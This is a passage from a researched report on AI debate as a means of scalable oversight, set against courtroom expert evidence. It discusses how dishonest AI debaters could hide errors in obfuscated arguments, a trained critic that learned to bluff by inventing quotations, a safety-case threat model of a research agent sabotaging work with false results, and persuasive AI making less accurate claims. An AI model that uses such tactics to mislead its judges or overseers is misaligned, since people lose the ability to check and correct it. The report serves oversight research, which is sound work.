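A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound or has one error. After checking ten steps and finding nothing wrong, the judge should lower the chance of an error only from 50% to 49.7%. The debaters' claims about the argument as a whole don't help the judge either, because they are the same whether or not there is an error.

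Making both debaters stronger does not necessarily solve the problem. A stronger Bob may find errors that a weaker one would miss, but a stronger Alice can build an argument that is harder to search. Even if they are equally able, Bob's task is much harder. In a debate that follows one branch at a time, Alice has to write out only the branch under dispute, while Bob may have to search the whole argument for an error. Ten more rounds would expand that argument from about a thousand final statements to about a million.

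Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. A dishonest debater could argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming each contains none. An honest debater knows at least one range must contain a factor, but finding it could mean breaking the RSA encryption that protects much internet traffic. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The judge might then see why the honest debater's failure to identify the false claim is weak evidence that the number is prime.

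The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest arguments also became long when debaters explained every step to someone without training. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments and reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

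An expert can be justified in trusting a conclusion because of concepts and instincts developed over years of practice, and another expert may accept a short argument for it. A lay judge needs a longer argument, which may not resemble how the expert reached the conclusion, so the expert's instincts may not help find an error in it. An honest debater may feel that the opponent is approaching a physics problem in a suspicious way but be unable to explain this feeling to someone who has never solved one. A wider gap in knowledge between debater and judge would tend to make the required argument longer, which provides more places to hide an error.

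The trials show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often they would work. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, but they describe examples and give no success rates. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. In free-form debates, the advantage of an obfuscated argument was less clear, because a dishonest debater already had easier tricks.

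### Whether courts face the same problem

Obfuscated arguments are probably much rarer in court than they would be between superhuman debaters. This is an inference from how trials work, since the jury research described earlier did not vary the number of steps in an expert's argument or test whether an opposing expert could find the error.

One reason is that an expert with a day or two in the witness box cannot present 1,000 steps that all have to be right, and a jury would probably stop listening to one who tried. Lawyers also have good reason to prefer a simple case, because they have to persuade people who will hear it only once.

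In federal civil cases, the disclosure rules described earlier give the other side weeks to search an expert's report for errors. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that AI debaters do something similar. Each would write out a full argument in advance, and the opponent could quote any unsupported passage from it. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. With that limit, debate would lose much of its advantage, because the original hope was to check a tiny part of an argument too large for anyone to write down.

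Opposing experts also tend to know where the other side is weak, because they have read the same textbooks and human experts' methods usually have known limitations. A competent defence expert could have found the blood-group error in Gary Dotson's trial and explained it in a few sentences. Many of the courtroom failures described earlier were also errors that a competent opposing expert could have found and explained briefly.

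The courtroom evidence mainly concerns whether a fact-finder recognises a flaw after an opponent has pointed it out. It contains little about whether an equally able opponent can find the flaw. Even very good results from juries would therefore not test this part of the reply about equal debaters.

Some complex litigation may come close to the obfuscated-arguments problem. In a large antitrust or patent case, an economist's estimate of damages can depend on hundreds of choices about which data to include, how to fill gaps and what to compare. The opposing economist may be sure that the total is far too high without being able to say which choices made it so. The same could happen in a dispute over millions of lines of software or a long chain of financial transactions. Courts can handle this difficulty without anyone finding the error. The opposing expert can present a separate estimate,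 and the judge can exclude a method that nobody has shown to be reliable. The party with the burden of proof also loses if the fact-finder remains unsure.

A debate judge could adopt a similar rule and reject any argument too long to check. That would protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it would also exclude sound ones that look the same. The most developed attempt to solve the problem is a more careful version of this rule.

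### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which researchers first published in 2025, changes what the second debater has to do. Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. He only has to state how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version of the protocol, which runs as follows:

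1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a starting reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice bet on, she gains points at his expense. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
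4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process with that claim.
5. When they reach a claim simple enough for the human judge, the judge's answer settles the final bet.

If Bob lies at the start and Alice is honest, he must eventually either contradict himself or disagree with the human judge. Because the stakes rise with each round, Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

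The argument with 1,000 steps and one unknown error shows how the protocol protects an honest Bob. Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents all the steps at once. Bob says that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and that exactly one is wrong, so the conclusion fails. Alice has to find a step where his probability is off. If she picks one at random and bets that his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 points 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 99.9 points once. Since she doesn't know where the error is either, her average gain is exactly zero and obfuscation no longer helps her.

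Now suppose all 1,000 steps are right and Bob is the liar. He can give the same probabilities and insist that exactly one step is wrong. Alice knows his verdict on the whole argument is completely mistaken, but on any single step he is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she can win almost nothing from him. The protocol cannot distinguish her sound argument from a flawed one, so it has to reject hers.

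Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts cannot make a large difference to its conclusion. They measure stability with a number, *ρ*. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, so a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. The table compares three arguments that a dishonest debater might make. The middle column gives the smallest share of the supporting steps that must be wrong if the conclusion is false, which is also the lowest chance that checking one at random will find an error.

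| Argument | Share of supporting steps that must be wrong | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps that must all be right | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 said to support the claim | 2% | 50 |
| A majority of 90 studies, with 60 said to support the claim | 25% | 4 |

In the last row, 15 of the 60 supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the judge is likely to find an error after checking only a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments and empirical science to be stable in this way, because both combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That seems right for a prosecution with several independent witnesses. It seems less likely for a long financial calculation, where one wrong figure can change the total, or for a mathematical proof, although a proof checker can verify many proofs without any debate.

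### What the protocol assumes

Besides stability, Alice must be able to correctly judge every smaller claim in her own argument. If she knows the answer to the main question only by instinct, and cannot break it into claims she can judge, she may lose even when she is telling the truth.

Bob must have somewhat more computing power than Alice and access to the same abilities. His workload grows very quickly with the number of claims Alice makes at once, so she can make only a few per round. If Alice were a different and much stronger model, she might know things that would let her beat his probabilities. Developers can limit this gap by using the same model for both debaters.

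The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. And it assumes that training finds the right strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good Bob exists, and their proof describes a procedure that would build him. But nobody can run the procedure, because every step requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

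An honest Bob can still win on average when Alice's argument is unstable, so the method needs stability to be useful but not to protect against false arguments. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability in the original version of the main theorem.

Researchers disagreed about how much the protocol had solved. In an online discussion of the first version, one critic admired the mathematics but thought the word "avoiding" in the title was misleading. The critic argued that the original problem was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, that a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting both, and that the protocol does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. Its defenders replied that it lets an honest debater resist obfuscation with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, which earlier protocols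 of this kind had not done. They agreed that nobody knew whether most important questions have stable arguments.

A later result supports part of the criticism. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob needs to understand the argument's structure, but he never has to know which claim is false.

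This protocol has stronger guarantees. They hold for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If Alice's answer is wrong and her argument has *d* levels, a single debate has at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of exposing her. For an argument of one level with *ρ* equal to 4, that is at least 25%. For five levels, the guarantee falls to 1 in 1,024, about as low as for the argument with 1,000 steps. The judge might then need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the error. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a complete search if each level had 99 claims. AI systems can repeat a debate thousands of times, which no court could do with a trial, but judging that many debates would still take a person a lot of time.

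Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to the human judge is through questions and answers. Better debate rules will therefore not solve the problem for arguments in which a single unknown error is fatal, unless researchers find additional structure to exploit. Debaters could use knowledge that lets them identify the faulty branch quickly, as when a mathematician senses which part of a proof is wrong. Researchers could also learn more about how people make judgements, so that a protocol does not have to treat the judge as a black box.

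These results make premise 2 more precise. If a sound and stable argument exists and the judge can reliably check its smallest claims, the debaters can be far more capable than the judge without defeating the protocol. But if the only arguments the judge can follow are long and fragile, equally capable debaters may be unable to help the judge. A wider gap between debaters and judge makes this failure more likely, because explaining the same conclusion to someone who knows less takes more steps, but the theory does not establish how quickly the risk grows.

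### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one for AI debate in 2025, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and keeps training it during use.

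The sketch depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once it is in use, and the setting can tolerate an occasional false answer without disaster. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim because they could let an agent win debates without telling the truth. The fourth claim makes average guarantees more useful, since a company can survive a few bad experimental results more easily than a single catastrophic action.

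Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, so their sketch covers agents that may outperform their human supervisors, but only to a limited degree. This is much more cautious than the position suggested by the 2018 theorem, which puts no upper bound on the debaters' power. The objection about much larger capability gaps therefore applies to systems that even this sketch, written by researchers who favour debate, does not cover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the sketch, describe prover-estimator debate as a contribution to such a safety case and say that many other gaps remain.

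## Experiments that vary the gap between adviser and judge

Experiments can come much closer than court cases to showing how quickly a judge's accuracy falls as the gap in ability between debaters and judge widens. Researchers pair advisers with stronger or weaker judges on questions with known answers, mostly using AI models and occasionally people. Court cases can't show this because nobody can randomly assign juries to ordinary and brilliant experts and then check the verdicts against known correct answers.

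### Elo ratings

To say how accuracy changes with the gap, researchers need a way to measure the gap. Chess players use the Elo rating, a skill scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect to score 50%. A player 100 points behind expects 36%, one 400 behind about 9%, and one 700 behind about 2%. Every further 400 points divides the odds of winning by ten, so a player 2,000 points behind has about one chance in 100,000.

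These predictions apply only to the game that produced the ratings. A chess master rated 700 points above a club player would beat that player almost every time, but that doesn't mean the master could talk the same player into a bad move 98% of the time. Judging advice is a different task from playing, and another master might be there to object.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, some amateur players tried a game called Deception Chess, meant as a small model of people taking advice from AI systems they cannot trust. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets help from three advisers who are better than both of them. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The player knows some advisers are lying, but not which ones.

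The player in the first game had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale. His advisers were at about 1500 to 1600, and his opponent, a computer program, was at perhaps 1200 to 1300. He was about 700 points behind his advisers and about 400 behind the program. He won the game, although his expected score against the program would have been about 9% if he had played alone.

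The player won without working out which adviser was honest. Afterwards he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain his confidence, and one of them talked him out of a poor move that the honest adviser had sincerely suggested. Later he rejected a sacrifice because it looked like a trick, although the honest adviser thought it would win easily.

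In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He could not follow a discussion of more than a move or two, so the advisers argued about general principles, and the honest one struggled to show why his were better. As time ran short, a dishonest adviser urged the player to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook at once, lost his queen and was later checkmated.

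Two games cannot show that deception works better when the gap is wider. The players, advisers and opponents were all different, the ratings came from different scales, and the newcomer had no rating. He also misread chess notation and thought that only one adviser was lying. Both games had a three-hour limit, and the newcomer might have avoided the losing capture with more time. Nobody played comparison games without advisers, and a player with an expected score of 9% will sometimes win anyway.

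### Rating models as debaters and judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of borrowed ratings by rating AI models at debate itself. In each three-round debate, one model played both debaters and the judge was also an AI model. The judge won if it picked the right answer, and the debaters' model won if the judge picked the wrong one. The researchers gave each of 13 models one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

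On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but their ratings as debaters hardly varied. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on reading comprehension and logic questions, but on a set of yes-or-no factual questions, neither rating varied much with general rating. They used only 20 questions from each set.

The rating for debaters is flat because a more capable model argues better for the true answer as well as the false one, and the improvements tend to cancel out. The reply about equally strong debaters predicts this. Premise 2 of the objection is also ambiguous, because the gap can widen when the judge gets weaker or when the debaters get stronger. In this experiment a weaker judge did harm, but stronger debaters did not. Superhuman AI would strengthen the debaters and leave human judges as they are,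 so the result is good news for debate if it continues to hold.

However, the study covers a small range of models. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to argue their side but did not train them to win. Such training might make a debater's strength matter more, because the debater could learn what misleads its particular judge.

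### Chains of judges

Developers might never need a judge to face a very large gap. People could judge debates between models slightly more capable than themselves, and once those models had proved honest, they could judge the next ones. Kenton and colleagues think that using each generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI development to proceed. If the generations are too far apart, developers might create intermediate judges. One researcher has suggested weakening a strong model by degrees, by adding controlled amounts of noise to its internal activity. A sceptic replied that a small change to a model can cause a sudden jump in ability, so the gaps might still be large.

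The chain succeeds only if every step does. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires each step to succeed about 99% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but also creates more points where the chain can fail.

Engels and colleagues' formula can show how these effects compete. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable system, so it succeeds 91% of the time. Suppose also that the system it must oversee is 800 points more capable than the overseer, and that general ability helps both sides equally.

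| Steps in the chain | Success of each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps works much better than a single step, but a chain of eight works worse than four. Engels and colleagues prove that without the overseer's initial advantage, a single step is the best choice, although it will usually fail. A chain therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, much as AI debate depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one.

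For debate, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, and less often against stronger systems. This is a very poor result, since a judge who picked a side at random would win a single debate 50% of the time. The estimate also assumes that the straight lines they fitted continue at the same slope out to 400 points, which is wider than any gap between the models they tested.

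The calculation also treats one correct verdict as successful oversight of a whole model. Developers would presumably hold thousands of debates before they trusted a model to judge others, and occasional random mistakes might then do little damage. A mistake the judge made on every question of a certain kind would be more serious. The next model could learn that mistake in training and then reward it when judging, so failures along the chain would no longer be independent.

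### Judges who can use a critic's help

A small gap does not ensure that a step in the chain succeeds. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap in each of five debater-judge pairings by the share of problems each side could solve alone. They compared how well the judge assessed solutions with a critic and under consultancy. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

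| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Points gained with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |

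The size of the gap in problem-solving does not explain the results. The top two rows have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points, but the critic helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. The critic also helped at the widest gap, 50 points. The two changes near zero could easily be due to chance.

The results better fit the two conditions described earlier, that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and that the judge checks the criticism. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic seems to have made this judge less careful. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge checked for itself at least 78% of the time in every format.

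They also ran a cleaner test of the judge's ability by giving the debates and consultancies from the first pairing to a stronger judge. Under consultancy, the score rose from 69.2 with the original judge to 80.5 with the stronger one. With a critic, it rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. The critic's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, mainly because the stronger judge needed less help. The weaker judge with a critic did slightly better than the stronger judge without one, which supports the idea that debate can make up for a gap between adviser and judge.

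However, this critic was not trying to deceive anyone. It could agree with a solution it thought was right, and nobody had trained it to win. All of the benefit came from its opening message rather than from later rounds of argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of a well-informed second opinion than of whether a judge can withstand a skilled liar.

Kenton and colleagues did train their critic to win, and found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit. They weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and by limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts then became unreliable sooner, and the critic learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the model that wrote the solution reply helped, and that model eventually solved nearly as many problems as one trained with the normal judge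 and no reply.

Even so, the basic gap in this experiment was modest. The full-strength judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone, and the model trained with debate reached about 75%. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. A person judging a superhuman system might make quite different mistakes.

Debate did worse in an experiment with much weaker judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Each model defended its own answer for five turns before one of two small models, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B. The judges averaged 19.6% accuracy without help and 49.2% after a debate. Picking at random between the two debaters' answers would have given 50%, so on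 average the debates narrowed the options to two but did not help the judges choose between them.

This is close to the problem Learned Hand described. The judges did better, at 57.0%, when the two models gave their arguments without responding to each other. The exchange may have made the arguments harder for such weak judges to follow.

Accuracy was highest, at 62.1%, when the advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement and could change their minds. The judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. This may work well with honest advisers, but it gives little protection against dishonest ones, and Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers are reliable. Jiang and colleagues also tested different judges with the same pair of advisers. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, while debate was ahead by about 3 points with stronger ones.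 Debate may therefore need a judge with some minimum level of ability, as Irving and Askell suspected, although these differences are small.

### People as judges

The study by Carro and colleagues is especially relevant to courts because it used human judges. It covers 507 judgments across five experiments, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 people who read a debate. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 did the reverse. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after a debate.

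The debate readers' final accuracy of 57.6% is weaker evidence for debate than their improvement, which the other readers did not show. With two possible answers, 92 people guessing at random would score at least that high about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores is small enough to be due to chance.

About half of the group started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, and much of the improvement came from them. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of the others rose from 62% to 70%. Debate corrected many misconceptions, but people who began with one were still wrong more often than not.

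Carro and colleagues chose judges without expertise in the topics, measured the judges' beliefs before the debate, and compared AI models using general benchmarks, but they did not measure the gap as a single number. The gap was probably large in general knowledge, but the questions were simple. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only given up on research into them. An honest debater could point out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was carrying passengers by 1976. Anyone can follow that argument, so the gap on these questions was bounded, as it usually is in court.

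The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps, with Sonnet perhaps too close to the debaters and Gemma too far behind. But they think the gap was probably largest for the human judges, who did improve. People and AI models differ in many ways besides capability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

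Combining several people's judgments helped somewhat more. In their analysis, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The members never met. Majority decisions were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. For comparison, a majority of three people who are each right 57.6% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will be right about 61% of the time. Voting would not help if the debaters had found an argument that misled most people in the same way.

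In another experiment, groups discussed the question after the debate, as a jury would. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. The discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about real juries, which may deliberate for days.

### The problem of extending a trend

The results of these experiments cannot be combined into a single curve of accuracy against the gap, because they measure the gap in different ways and no one knows how to convert between them. For example, no one knows what difference in the share of programming problems solved, or what degree of lay ignorance of aviation history, would match a 274-point difference on Chatbot Arena. Even with a common scale, researchers would have to extend the curve far beyond the gaps they measured to cover superhuman debaters.

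Two invented curves show how badly this can go wrong. Let *g* be the gap in rating points between debaters and judge, and suppose that the judge's accuracy follows one of these formulas:

Curve A: 0.70 + 0.10e^(−*g*/200)

Curve B: 0.50 + 0.30e^(−*g*/600)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and each exponential term shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Accuracy on curve A levels off at 70%, so the judge stays useful however strong the debaters become. On curve B it falls towards 50%, no better than a coin toss.

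| Gap in points | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 400 | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 70.0% | 51.1% |

At a gap of 100 points, the curves differ by less than one percentage point. A researcher would need about 32,000 verdicts on questions with known answers to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. At 400 points, about 500 verdicts would be enough.

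Courtroom data are like measurements from only the left-hand end of these curves, because the gap in court is always between one human and another, though nobody has put jurors and expert witnesses on a rating scale. The evidence within that range is also imprecise. Spencer's estimate of how often juries convict people who are not guilty had a standard error of 7 percentage points, about ten times the difference between the curves at a gap of 100 points. Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiments had known answers but only two levels of difficulty.

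More courtroom evidence of the same kind would therefore do little to settle how judges would fare against superhuman debaters. Testing people against the strongest AI debaters available, which already argue more persuasively in writing than expert humans do, would be more useful. Such experiments could rule out some accounts of how judges' accuracy changes as the gap widens, but not a sudden collapse at gaps wider than those tested. Experimenters also have to know the right answers. A proof checker can help with this in fields such as mathematics, but elsewhere it becomes harder as the debaters overtake the experts who would write the answer key.

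## AI persuasion and the errors judges make

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems argue more persuasively in writing than expert humans. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The results are relevant to the persuasive part of the capability gap, though none of the experiments was a debate.

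### AI against expert human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a proposal for British government policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system arguing for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with that group.

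| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, because the best in each group could win £1,000. Only about the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants went on to face the AI systems. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

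In this test, elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public, and AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than the public. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and the highest was 4 points below AI's.

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI systems that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They had trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching, and still trailed them by 4.1 points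 afterwards. The table's figure of 4.6 is smaller than 6.0 because it combines the AI's results from all three experiments.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. These donations were small, but they cost participants money, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

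None of these experiments shows how often AI would lead a judge to the wrong verdict. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. No opponent answered the persuader, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. Participants could also keep their opinions, whereas a debate judge has to choose a side.

When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading would not help a debate judge who gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

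AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This modestly supports the premise that the size of the capability gap matters, although the experiment measured persuasion rather than error.

### The effect of speed and length

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version of the AI that gave replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

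Hackenburg and colleagues think the restriction worked by reducing how much information the AI could present. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only by about half as much.

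Volume is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

Court limits on speaking time and written argument work similarly. This result suggests that such limits save time and also stop a side from winning by sheer volume. Speech may narrow the gap further. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak well over 100, and an AI system speaking aloud would have to go slowly enough for jurors to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, but they note that people may be more persuasive in a courtroom, where rapport and the speaker's standing could matter more. The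 chat system may also have slowed the human persuaders unnecessarily, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply.

The result may not hold for more capable systems. A 55-word limit restricts how much a debater says, but not how well it chooses its words. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models, the newest from the first half of 2026, and instructed them to persuade by providing information. A model trained on a particular judge's verdicts could learn which 55 words work best, and a system with more capacity for search could compare thousands of versions before sending one. The restricted AI already matched coached elite debaters, so choosing words even slightly better could put it ahead again.

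Tight length limits also make it harder to explain the truth. Kenton and colleagues warn that limiting their critic's messages to no more than 150 words kept it from making detailed points that might have helped the judge. This problem is likely to grow as the knowledge gap between the AI and the judge widens and explanations have to be longer.

### Whether persuasive AI is less accurate

Persuasion is more worrying when the most persuasive arguments aren't the most accurate. An earlier study also led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that AI systems' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing a fact-check, but that methods that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Training that rewarded persuasion made the systems 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling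 the most persuasive models to use plenty of information also lowered their accuracy.

Persuasiveness and accuracy do not have to conflict. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate examples, accuracy rose by 4.9 points, with no detectable change in persuasiveness. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones given the same training. The danger seems to come from rewarding persuasion alone, which is what debate training does if the opponent and judge fail to catch false claims.

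People without an opponent's help caught very few false claims. In the newer experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

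An AI debate has an opponent who can point out false claims, but this gets harder as the number of claims grows. If about a fifth of 37 claims were false, the opponent would have seven to answer, and refuting a claim often takes more words than making it. The original debate rules reduce this problem by letting a debater win by proving a single flaw, so each extra claim gives the opponent another chance to win. Experiments in which a judge reads a prose exchange and picks the more convincing side lack that protection.

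### Equally persuasive debaters

Two equally persuasive debaters should cancel out some of each other's influence, but nobody has tested this by setting the AI systems from these experiments against each other on questions with known answers. There is better evidence that unequal persuaders do not cancel out. In the experiment on real appeals described earlier, reported in full in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), all the AI judges tended to favour the stronger advocate. According to that paper, a judge's persuadability is always relative to the advocates in the test, so a judge who resists today's models may not resist later ones.

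Advocates of equal ability can still present their cases differently. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that when one side slanted its presentation, the verdicts of 369 participants moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

The efforts of two debaters who argue equally well cancel out only if the judge is as easy to convince of the truth as of the falsehood. On a question that most people get wrong, the debater defending the popular mistake starts with an advantage that an equally skilled opponent may not be able to overcome.

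### Systematic judge errors

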